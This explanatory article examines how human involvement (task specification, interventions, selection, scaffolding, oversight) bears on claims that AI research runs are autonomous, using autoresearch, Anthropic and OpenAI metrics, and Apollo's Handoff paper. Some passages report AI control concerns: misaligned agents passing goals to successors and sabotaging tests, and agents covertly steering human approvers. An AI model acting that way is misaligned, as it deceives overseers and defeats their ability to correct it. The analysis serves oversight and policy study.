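# How Much Human Involvement an "Autonomous" AI Research Run May Contain

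## What an AI research run is and where people enter it

An AI research run is one attempt by an AI system to carry a research task from instruction to result. The system is usually an agent, meaning a language model connected to software that lets it read files, write and execute code, and act on the results. Runs in which the research is about AI itself get special attention because they bear on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems contribute to the development of more capable AI systems. In its full form, RSI would happen without people. AI companies and governments try to judge how close that is with automation milestones, which are stated levels of AI research ability that they treat as significant once a system reaches them. Whether a system has reached a milestone tends to depend on the meaning of "autonomous" or a similar word. The word is hard to apply because a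 person always wrote the instructions and usually did much more.

### A small public example

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released the code for *autoresearch*, a research project that anyone with one suitable graphics processor can repeat. An agent is given a small but real set-up for training a language model and experiments with it overnight (Karpathy, 2026). The project has three main files. `prepare.py` fetches the training data and contains the code that scores a model, and nobody edits it. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, about 630 lines, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` is a page of plain-English instructions that a person writes for the agent.

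To start a run, the person opens a coding agent such as Claude or Codex in the folder, turns off its permission checks and asks it to read `program.md` and begin. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks its validation bits per byte, roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better, so the agent keeps the change if the score fell, discards it otherwise, and then tries another. At five minutes each, it can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

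One published run went through 83 experiments and kept 15 changes, according to the website Garry's List. A typical change halved the batch (the amount of text the model processes between updates) so that more training steps fit into the five minutes. Karpathy's best-known run was longer, with 700 experiments over two days, and found 20 changes that improved training. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model and trained it 11% faster. Training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to the newsletter writer adlrocha in *Auto-research*.

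People can enter a run like this in four ways. The largest in autoresearch is the *task specification*, which is everything people tell the system before the run: the question, the measure of success, the materials and the limits. Karpathy chose all of these. He asked how to get the best small model out of five minutes of training, supplied the data and starting code, and, as the main limit, let the agent change only one file. Much depends on this specification. Karpathy wrote, as Kahn quotes him, that agents could work this way on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", but many research questions have no such metric until somebody invents one.

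An *intervention* is any human input to the work between the start and end of a run, and a *hint* is an intervention that carries information about how to solve the task. Autoresearch is designed to run without interventions once its loop starts, and the software vendor Verdent describes an indefinite loop that requires no human interaction. But the number of interventions depends on where one puts the start and end of a run. Karpathy expects people to keep rewriting `program.md` to find the instructions that give the fastest progress. If someone reads the log in the morning, adds a line of advice to the file and starts a new run, the advice reaches the agent but doesn't count as an intervention in either run.

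*Selection* is human choice among ideas, runs or results, before or after the work. No human selects anything inside the loop, which keeps or discards changes based on their scores. Outside the loop, Karpathy picked the problem, decided to try the 20 surviving changes on a larger model, and chose what to publish. Selection also happens across people. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, posted that an overnight run on company data had produced a 19% gain from 37 experiments. People whose runs produced nothing had less reason to post.

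The last kind of contribution is *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a working procedure. Here that includes the coding agent's own software, which someone else built, and Karpathy's arrangement of files and keep-or-discard routine. The *grader*, the program or person that scores a result, is the evaluation code in `prepare.py`. These categories overlap. For example, `program.md` is specification because it sets the task, but it is also scaffolding because it prescribes a way of working. The choice of label matters little as long as a count of human contributions includes the file once.

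### Six phases of research and six levels of automation

Tuning a short training script is a small part of what AI researchers do. The most detailed public list of their tasks is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by three researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. They modelled it on O\*NET, the US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations task by task, after finding O\*NET's own entry for computer scientists too vague to be useful. One task in that entry, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers most of the job. Their list divides AI research and development, or AI R&D, into more than sixty tasks under six headings. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an entry in an online vocabulary, gives the headings as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

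Deciding means choosing what to work on, including whether a promising method deserves a larger trial. Designing turns a question into an experiment, and building produces the code, data and infrastructure it needs. The Epoch AI list puts three groups of tasks under "run": watching training and evaluation runs and rescuing them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping the models that serve users available. Running can be as simple as executing a script, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring large training runs as relying on rules of thumb and improvised repairs. Analyzing means working out what the results mean, which feeds the next round of ideas. Communicating means getting the findings to whoever has to act on them.

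Under these headings, the division of work in autoresearch looks uneven. The agent did nearly all of the running and much of the building, since it wrote every change to the training code. It made hundreds of small decisions about what to try next, but Karpathy made the one large decision about what the work was for. He also fixed the design, so that every experiment ran for the same length of time and was scored the same way. Analysis only required comparing two numbers. A person announced the results, although the agent left a log.

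The Epoch AI researchers rate each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it. The table illustrates each level with a version of the same task, keeping a training run healthy, which falls under the "run" heading. These six versions do not come from the taxonomy.

| Level | What the rating means | Keeping a training run healthy |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing. | An engineer watches the charts and restarts the run by hand after a crash. |
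| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up, but the way the work happens, and who does it, stays the same. | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
| AL2, assists | AI brings meaningful speed-ups or improvements on parts of the task. A person mostly drives, and reviews everything. | A model writes a script that flags odd values. The engineer checks the script and handles every alarm. |
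| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close human direction. A person still makes the calls and joins the pieces. | An agent diagnoses a failure and drafts two repairs. The engineer picks one and fits it in. |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects course and approves outputs. | The engineer asks the agent to keep the run healthy, then approves each repair and sometimes redirects it. |
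| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. | The agent keeps the run healthy from start to finish and no engineer steps in. |

The labels AL0 to AL5 appear in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rates its own research on this scale. Mint describes the top level more strictly than the original wording, which allows "little or no human involvement" and so leaves "little" open to interpretation. In Mint's description, an AL5 system finds a problem, works out what needs doing, and develops, tests and deploys a solution, all without a person. That is far more demanding than finishing an assigned task. Autoresearch is arguably AL5 under the original wording, if the task is "improve this script against this score", but it doesn't meet Mint's description because Karpathy found the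 problem.

Each task is rated separately, so a company could be at AL5 for running experiments and AL1 for deciding which ones to run, a difference that an average over the list would hide. The researchers call the ratings "quite subjective", and Epoch AI's newsletter carries a notice that such posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. The list might also become outdated. AI systems may have no use for some human tasks, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, and they may make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research. In that case, every task on the list could stay at AL2 while the important work happened outside it.

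### Autonomy and ability

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a choice that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a better system. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can have a great deal on a simple, well-bounded job.

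Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. An *operator* plans and leads the work, calling on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction but no longer does the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs consent for a consequential action. An *observer* can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot give any other input. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one imaginary agent, changing only the user's role while keeping the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

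The dispute over whether autoresearch was new illustrates the difference. Critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies such as Google and Microsoft have used for years to search automatically for better model designs. He answered that the older methods were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Both sides can be right, since an old AutoML search could also run overnight unattended, and autoresearch was new mostly in its ability to produce good ideas.

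A run that nobody touched is therefore poor evidence of skill unless the result was also good. It is just as easy to underrate a system whose every step is approved by company staff, because it may do equally well without them, and nobody will find out until they stop approving. Feng and colleagues propose a test called the assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen pass mark, a standby user gives it the help an approver would give, then the help a consultant would give, and so on until it passes. The test finds the least involvement with which the agent succeeds, which is more useful for judging automation than the involvement it happened to get. They also warn that an agent that earns money alone and one that earns it after a simple click of approval pose similar risks, yet only the first would pass a pass-or-fail test of full autonomy.

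The scheme needs one adjustment before it can be applied to research without people, because Feng and colleagues count another AI system as a possible user. An agent that consults a second agent at every step therefore ranks low on their scale even if no human is involved. Their levels and the AL ratings both use the numbers 1 to 5, but the levels describe how an agent is designed, while the AL ratings describe who does a piece of work.

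### Contribution and oversight

*Oversight*, in the sense that matters for autonomy, is human power to watch, pause or stop a run without contributing to its result. If the only person involved is an observer with an off-switch, any result is what the agent would have produced with nobody present. Task specification, intervention, selection and scaffolding, by contrast, all shape the result.

Other writers use "oversight" more broadly. For Chan and colleagues, an actor has oversight of AI R&D to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. That definition is sensible for safety, where the aim is to catch errors, but it is less suited to judging autonomy because it doesn't separate checking the work from contributing to it. A reviewer who finds a bug and sends the work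 back has told the agent that something is wrong and perhaps where, which will improve the next version.

The narrow definition also has a difficult case. Suppose a person who can only stop runs ends ten that look unpromising and lets the eleventh finish. That person added nothing to the eleventh run, but its reported success still depends on human judgement because the person selected which run would finish. Stopping a run because it is dangerous counts as oversight, but stopping it because the research is going badly contributes to the research.

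An AI research run can have extensive oversight but very little human contribution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures the share of research that AI performs separately from the oversight of AI agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform that August. An automated monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. These are the company's own figures, and they describe extensive monitoring in which people take almost no direct part.

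A rule that counted oversight as human involvement would perversely prevent any properly supervised run from qualifying as autonomous. A company could stay below a milestone indefinitely by keeping someone ready to stop the run, which it should do anyway.

### Why governments want these milestones

A *warning trigger* is an automation milestone that obliges someone to report, review or act. Governments have reason to want one tied to AI research, so that they have notice before a large *speed-up* (how many times faster research progresses with AI than it would without). Chan and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems produce software improvements that yield more capable AI systems, which then produce further improvements. Many copies could work in parallel around the clock, as long as there is computing power for them. Chan and colleagues say that the evidence for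 this loop is limited and that scarce computing power could dampen it. But public institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and faster research would not by itself speed them up. With notice, a government could decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and where to set its other thresholds.

A single successful run is weak evidence that research could continue without people, though it makes a tempting trigger because it has a date and somebody can check it. The run may be the best of many attempts, the task may have happened to suit the system, and people may have done groundwork that they would have to repeat for the next task. One run also doesn't measure the pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar point about public benchmarks, which cannot show how much AI is speeding up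 AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies, which also have the most at stake in how it looks.

Stronger evidence would come from *self-sustaining research*, which keeps producing improvements, including to the system that does it, without further human contributions. One can state this condition formally in terms of whether each round of gains is enough to bring about the next. Autoresearch does not come close to meeting it because, as Kahn points out, the agent was improving a different and much smaller model, so after 700 experiments it was no better at research than at the start. Karpathy still expects the large laboratories to do the same thing at scale, with swarms of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges". His two-day run cannot show whether human contributions are optional,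 because he wrote the question, built the grader and carried the results to the larger model himself.

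## Three views of how much human involvement is allowed

Karpathy's two-day run counts as autonomous research under some definitions and falls well short under others. These definitions reflect three views. On the strict view, no people may remain in the process. On the delegated-task view, people may set the goal and judge the output, and autonomy concerns what happens in between. On the speed-up view, the main question is how much faster research goes, and it matters little who is still involved. Anthropic used all three views in 2026 for different purposes, so they aren't quite rivals, but people do quote figures based on one view to support claims that depend on another.

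### The strict view

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the strict view. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies how AI systems might come to act against their developers' wishes. It uses "Handoff" for the process by which AI companies delegate AI R&D to the agents they run internally, and describes Handoff as complete once agents develop their own successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization".

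They divide the process into three functions. *Execution* is the research itself, such as writing code, filtering training data, and supplying the reward signal that scores a model's outputs during training. *Review* includes watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their goals, plans and results. *Decision-making* consists of setting direction and authorization. Setting direction means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or loosening the monitoring of agents.

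Pistillo and colleagues call Handoff complete only when agents have both the ability and the authority to perform all three functions. Anthropic's definition of full RSI, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", requires only the ability. A company that had such a system but still required its chief scientist to sign off on every training run would have reached full RSI in Anthropic's sense, but not complete Handoff. It could then complete Handoff very quickly, because the ability, which takes years to build, would already exist and granting the authority would take only one decision.

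The strict view also counts oversight as involvement. Under Apollo's definition, someone who only reads the logs and can stop a run is reviewing, so Handoff is incomplete. This definition makes more sense given Pistillo and colleagues' concern about people losing control of AI development, though it would be a strange way to measure what an AI system can do.

Their argument starts from the fact that AI companies can't yet guarantee that a model will pursue the goals its developers intend, or reliably detect one that doesn't. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, meaning to have the wrong goals. If a misaligned agent works on its successor, it could pass on its goals and sabotage the tests that would expose them. The successor would be more capable and could do the same thing better. People can interrupt this cycle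 as long as they review the work or authorize the next step. Once nobody does, the only remaining checks are other AI systems, which may have the same blind spots, so removing the last human reviewer matters much more than removing one of ten.

Pistillo and colleagues also argue that companies won't stop at partial automation. A research process can only go as fast as its slowest stage, and once agents do most of the work, the slowest stages are the ones people still do. The size of this effect is given by Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If people keep a share *h* of the work, measured by the time it originally took, and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole process goes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. If people keep a tenth of the work, the speed-up can never exceed 10, however fast the AI is. Halving the human share to a twentieth raises the limit to 20,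 and halving it again raises it to 40. Each further removal of people therefore adds more speed than the last, so the more a company has already automated, the more speed it gives up by stopping. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

The three functions are at different stages. Pistillo and colleagues think that companies have nearly finished handing off execution. For review, they compare the 50 or so cases a week that reach people at Anthropic with the total number of transcripts (records of an agent's session). The company's after-the-fact monitoring flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read one in a million at most. This figure covers only monitoring for dangerous behaviour, which is half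 of what they mean by review, and they note that little public data exists on anything else. Researchers at Anthropic may still read a large share of the experimental results.

Decision-making is the least advanced, and the report overstates how far it has passed to agents. According to its summary, Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D means that decisions such as safety assessments and deployment are increasingly passing to agents. But people supervise, correct and approve the work at that level, and a later section says that humans make the consequential go/no-go decisions and set the higher-level research directions.

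King (2026) makes a similar demand outside AI companies, in the automation of laboratory science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy, however valuable the predictions are. People give a predictive model its problem, training data and measure of success. The model doesn't necessarily choose the question, propose explanations, or design an experiment to distinguish between them. This description fits autoresearch rather well, except that Karpathy's agent did design experiments.

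King's definition of an AI Scientist allows some human involvement, since it requires only "a specified degree of autonomy". He credits Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, with discovering new knowledge autonomously. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robotics and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. But its designers had picked the field, so someone who held the strict view would have to deny that it discovered anything autonomously, even though it did far more of the science than a model that only predicts.

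The strict view is hardest to apply when people are present but don't affect the outcome. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly instructed to favour. If a research director approves whatever the agents propose, Handoff is formally incomplete because a human authorizes every step, but the protection that made the last human so important is gone. Counting approvals therefore can't establish whether people still control the process, and anyone who applies the strict view has to find out what the approvers would refuse.

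### The delegated-task view

Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect to complete Handoff between 2027 and 2028, and cite OpenAI's plans among their evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that "can work under human supervision". By definition, such a system would not complete Handoff. OpenAI's milestones fit the delegated-task view, which allows a person to assign a piece of research and take back the result.

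OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached an earlier milestone, the "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. Under this definition, a person has to define the tasks and may keep directing the work. OpenAI also said that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

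The definition is too loose for the delegated-task view. If autonomy concerns the stretch between instruction and result, a milestone should specify how much help the system may get during that stretch, and this one doesn't. A system could therefore count as a research intern whether it needs correcting every hour or not at all. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. (An AI classifier sorted the sessions, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.)

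The best argument for the delegated-task view is that people already judge each other this way. At Anthropic, by its own account, new employees get tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they get goals, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. Only the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An engineer given a goal works independently in any ordinary sense, even though a manager supplied the question. Likewise, a doctoral student who solves a supervisor's problem alone has done research. It seems odd to demand more of a machine, at least if the aim is to compare its abilities with a person's.

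The view also gives an evaluator something to measure, because a delegated task has a start, an end and an outcome. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment scored how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents used ten times as many hours, though many of those ran in parallel.

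People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic concluded that setting direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". This is close to full autonomy on the delegated-task view, but on the strict view people kept the most important function. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products, a problem that a researcher responsible for the whole question would have had to address next.

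Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, applies this approach to a whole company. According to Mint, Anthropic built it from internal work records, including Slack messages. It rated the work on the scale from AL0 to AL5. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4 ("leads"), up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above. Anthropic also stated that Claude was "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of the work, so none of it reached AL5 and at least 64% was at AL3.

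The index reports that on a quarter of Anthropic's research, people have moved from doing the work to asking for it and approving it. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) keeps "leads" in quotation marks, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) changes it to "drives". The Bloomberg report then adds that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, as if that were a separate portion, so a reader could easily conclude that a quarter of Anthropic's research happens without people.

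Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. It also used Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded. A model might rate Claude's work too generously, but gaps in the records could be a bigger problem. If someone changes the course of a project in a conversation over lunch, Slack has no record of it, and the agent looks more independent than it was. The written record might also omit a long agent run that nobody discussed, which would have the opposite effect. If the method and record-keeping habits stayed the same between February and August, the rise from under 1% to 26% is more believable than either figure, because it would take a lot of rating error to produce a rise that large.

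A company-wide percentage also can't show how the work Claude leads is distributed. The index would be the same whether Claude led about a quarter of the tasks in every line of research, or every task in a quarter of the lines and none elsewhere. In the first case, people would be doing part of every project. In the second, some lines would already be running from question to result with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues raise this problem, which matters a great deal for RSI because RSI could begin in a single line of research. Comparing companies doesn't help either, because OpenAI sorts its agents' work with the same Epoch AI list of tasks but reports how often the agents succeed, not their automation levels.

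The delegated-task view also leaves out the human work between tasks, which is a larger limitation for anyone who wants to know whether research could continue without people. Each successful delegation might have needed a person to think of a good question and recognise a good answer. OpenAI's data suggest that the agents do little of this work, since high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text they produce. This evidence is weak, though, because a one-sentence decision can take ten thousand lines to implement.

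### The speed-up view

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the clearest version of the speed-up view in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a post online by the end of 2024. He measures an AI system by how much it accelerates research labour. A system gives a *Y*-fold acceleration if it helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having all its employees work *Y* times faster would. The baseline is employees who have only the AI tools that were public in January 2023. The company may spend as much on running the AI as on salaries, and it gets a reasonable time to adapt, such as six months.

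The definition doesn't specify whether the employees are still involved. Greenblatt expects a threefold system to work partly in close collaboration with people and partly alone on longer tasks, asking for help when needed, but he treats the mix as a minor detail.

| Level | Greenblatt's description | Overall AI progress | Length of task it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | Feels like a fairly junior engineer, but very fast, persistent and knowledgeable. Sometimes does really stupid things. | about 1.6 times faster | 4 hours |
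| 10x AI | Feels like a median engineer at a top AI company, though somewhat less robust than a person. | about 3.2 times faster | 2 days |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Beats top experts at virtually all work that a person could do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. | very unclear; he has seen estimates of about 15 times | over a year |
| Very generally superhuman AI | Far more capable than people at virtually all cognitive tasks. | no estimate | no estimate |

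These are rough guesses, and Greenblatt puts three question marks after the task lengths for the two lower levels. Overall progress rises less than labour does because research also needs compute, the processing power on which experiments run. He assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from better software and that AI labour leaves the other three-fifths unchanged. If a fraction *t* of the extra labour goes to waste because there isn't enough compute, overall progress goes

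3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (*Y* − 1)(1 − *t*)]

times faster. For a threefold system with *t* at 25%, this comes to 1.6. With no waste it is 1.8, and with half the extra labour wasted it is 1.4. The same formula gives his range for a tenfold system, from 2.8 to 4.6. His central figure of 3.2 implies a waste of about 39%, in keeping with his remark that compute becomes a tighter bottleneck as labour speeds up.

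Human help stops mattering only at the third level. Greenblatt later wished he had included another level for full automation of AI R&D, probably somewhat below the third. AI progress could be several times faster before anyone could run a laboratory without people. On the speed-up view, that is the main reason to pay attention before AI reaches full autonomy.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, used the same reasoning against Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that February that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D, because it was not close to being able to fully automate the research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that AI could dramatically accelerate research without fully automating it. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran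 all the experiments and analysed all the results while people kept control of the overall direction, AI progress could still become massively faster, with many of the same dangers.

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction is 5%, research could go up to 20 times faster with people still making every decision about direction, given enough compute. That limit also explains why companies might want to remove the last people.

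METR found a related weakness in Anthropic's main evidence. Anthropic had asked 16 employees, among other things, whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", the most reassuring option, and Anthropic followed up with them. The survey defined "unlikely" as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR also objected, in the version of its review that it recommends to readers, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Replacement is also the wrong test for acceleration, because a model that made all 16 respondents three times as productive but could replace none of them would have passed the survey.

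METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. It rated the point about acceleration as a significant issue, but not one that changed the conclusion. (Anthropic had a veto over publication of the review and didn't use it.) The review shows that a model's inability to do the whole job is a bad reason to think it hasn't sped up research, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had sped research up by any particular amount.

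The speed-up view requires measuring the speed-up, which is difficult because nobody can observe the same laboratory working without AI. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with the company's best model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR distrusts such answers because its earlier randomised trials suggest that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The amount of work agents do is easier to measure. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues report 5.7 by November. But OpenAI warns that the relationship between this ratio and actual research progress is uncertain, and the company's compute had also grown. In November 2026, METR tried to estimate the acceleration at Anthropic more directly,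 with access to internal evidence.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out a problem with his definition. Companies now use AI models heavily during training, to generate data and grade answers. Employees working twice as fast couldn't do that by hand, so a fairly ordinary model might already count as more than doubling research labour. Greenblatt replied that he meant only the work that employees would otherwise do, or typically do. The commenter answered that a model could then fall below the twofold threshold even if it set off very rapid progress, because it might be mediocre at normal staff work but extremely good at mass-producing training exercises for other models. The fix suggested in the thread was to count a system if it doubles ordinary labour or if overall AI progress becomes 1.5 times faster for any reason. That probably works, but it no longer measures labour alone, which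 was Greenblatt's reason for choosing the measure.

### Where the views part

In a hypothetical laboratory, agents do all the research, but five people meet for an hour every Monday to choose the week's questions. On the strict view, this laboratory is not autonomous. On the delegated-task view, it is autonomous between meetings. On the speed-up view, the label matters less than how much research now gets done in a week. The disagreement is about the meeting, so more facts about the agents wouldn't settle it. It would help to know whether the laboratory needs the meeting, how often, and whether research would stop without it. The same questions apply to each of the four human contributions, and the answers probably differ.

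Interventions are the easiest to remove, because people can stop answering the agents' questions and see whether the runs still succeed. Scaffolding keeps working after its builders leave, so the test is whether the agents can repair and extend it themselves. Selection can continue after a run has ended, when somebody decides which results deserve a larger trial, so people who observe only the run will miss it. Task specification can't be removed entirely, because somebody built the first system and told it to begin. Even the strict view has to allow that first instruction, or nothing could qualify, but it can reasonably require that no further instructions are necessary.

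It therefore matters whether human work recurs with each run. The Monday meeting takes five hours of human time a week whether the agents carry out ten runs or ten thousand. Suppose that each run also needed an hour of human help. Five people working 40 hours each could then support at most 200 runs a week, no matter how fast the agents became. Human work severely limits the pace of research if it grows with the number of runs, but hardly limits it if it is done once or takes a fixed amount of time. The delegated-task view tends to obscure this difference because it is applied to one run at a time.

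The hardest and most disputed question is whether research would stop if the five people stayed at home. If it would, they can halt everything, a power that no monitoring system provides. Those who take the strict view have good reason to care about losing this power. But people who benefit from fast research, and whose competitors are also going fast, may never use it, so those who hold the speed-up view don't find it very reassuring.

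Research might also continue without the meeting but get worse. Anthropic takes seriously the objection that choosing problems matters most, but replies that AI research seldom advances through flashes of insight. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. It adds that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, though it allows that larger models and more data might never produce good judgement. It also says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. A laboratory that cancelled its Monday meeting might therefore see no change for a long time, either because the meeting was useless or because it hadn't been needed yet.

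## Task specifications written by people

The five people at the Monday meeting write only task specifications, so their share of the research depends on what those specifications contain. A specification such as "Improve our models" leaves nearly all of the research to the agents. But if they name a script, a target score and two changes worth trying, they may have done the hardest part before the run begins, even though the log would show no human intervention during the run.

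### The parts of a specification

A specification can include a question, a measure of success, starting materials, a budget or other limits, and a list of known dead ends. Suppose the task is to improve the script that trains a small language model. A question such as "why does the model learn so slowly in its first thousand steps?" already contains a finding, because somebody had to notice the slow start. It also narrows the search to one part of training.

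The measure of success often matters more. "A better model" could mean one that is cheaper to run, more accurate or less likely to make things up, and an agent left to choose could spend a week on the wrong goal. A person who picks a score that a computer can calculate in five minutes makes that choice for the agent and also makes trial and error practical.

Starting materials can contain the answer more directly. A wasteful script offers easy improvements, and a comment in the code such as "this step is slow" points to one. The budget also carries information, because a limit of five minutes per experiment is only sensible if useful changes show up within that time, which somebody had to find out or guess. A note about a dead end, such as "larger batches don't help here", saves the agent from repeating experiments that somebody already ran.

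Nothing in the specification counts as a hint, because the agent receives it before the run starts. The same sentence about batches would be a hint if a person typed it in an hour into the run. A milestone that forbids hints but does not cover the specification mostly encourages people to write longer instructions.

### One task at three widths

People can also define the same task narrowly or broadly. The table shows who supplies each part when the task is to lower a script's loss (the error that training tries to reduce), make training cheaper, or decide what to work on next.

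| Part | "Lower this script's loss below a given value" | "Make training cheaper" | "Decide what to work on next" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People supply it in full. | People supply the aim. The agent chooses which cost to attack. | The agent supplies it. |
| Measure of success | People supply a number on a known test. | The agent has to define "cheaper" and check that quality holds up. | The agent has to argue for what would count as progress. |
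| Starting materials | People supply the script and data. | The agent finds the relevant code. | The agent finds the code and the results of earlier projects. |
| Budget | People fix it for each experiment. | People fix a total and the agent divides it. | The agent judges how much the question is worth. |
| Dead ends | The script already reflects many of them. | The agent has to find most of them. | The agent has to know what the whole field has tried. |

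These widths roughly match the stages Anthropic's employees progress through, from making assigned fixes to working toward goals to choosing problems. There is less evidence for the wider tasks.

One narrow task specification is a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. People set the goal and the measure in advance, so the model only had to rewrite the code, time it and try again.

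Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The same model would have achieved a smaller number if the starting code had been more efficient. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all started from the same code.

Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions by difficulty. In the hardest category, "open-ended", both the solution and the criteria for success are unclear, according to the news article *RSI Is the New AGI*. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, compared with about 90% on trivial tasks.

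Anthropic's example of an open-ended task began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and about two hours later Claude had found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The engineer wrote very little, but the problem was clear and anyone could check whether the jobs had stopped crashing. "Make training cheaper" is harder to specify, since an agent can easily cut the cost by making the model worse. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its open-ended tasks had an obvious test of success.

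In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, the agents could try any method, but people set a direction that included a fixed score to improve, which specified the task much more than a topic alone would.

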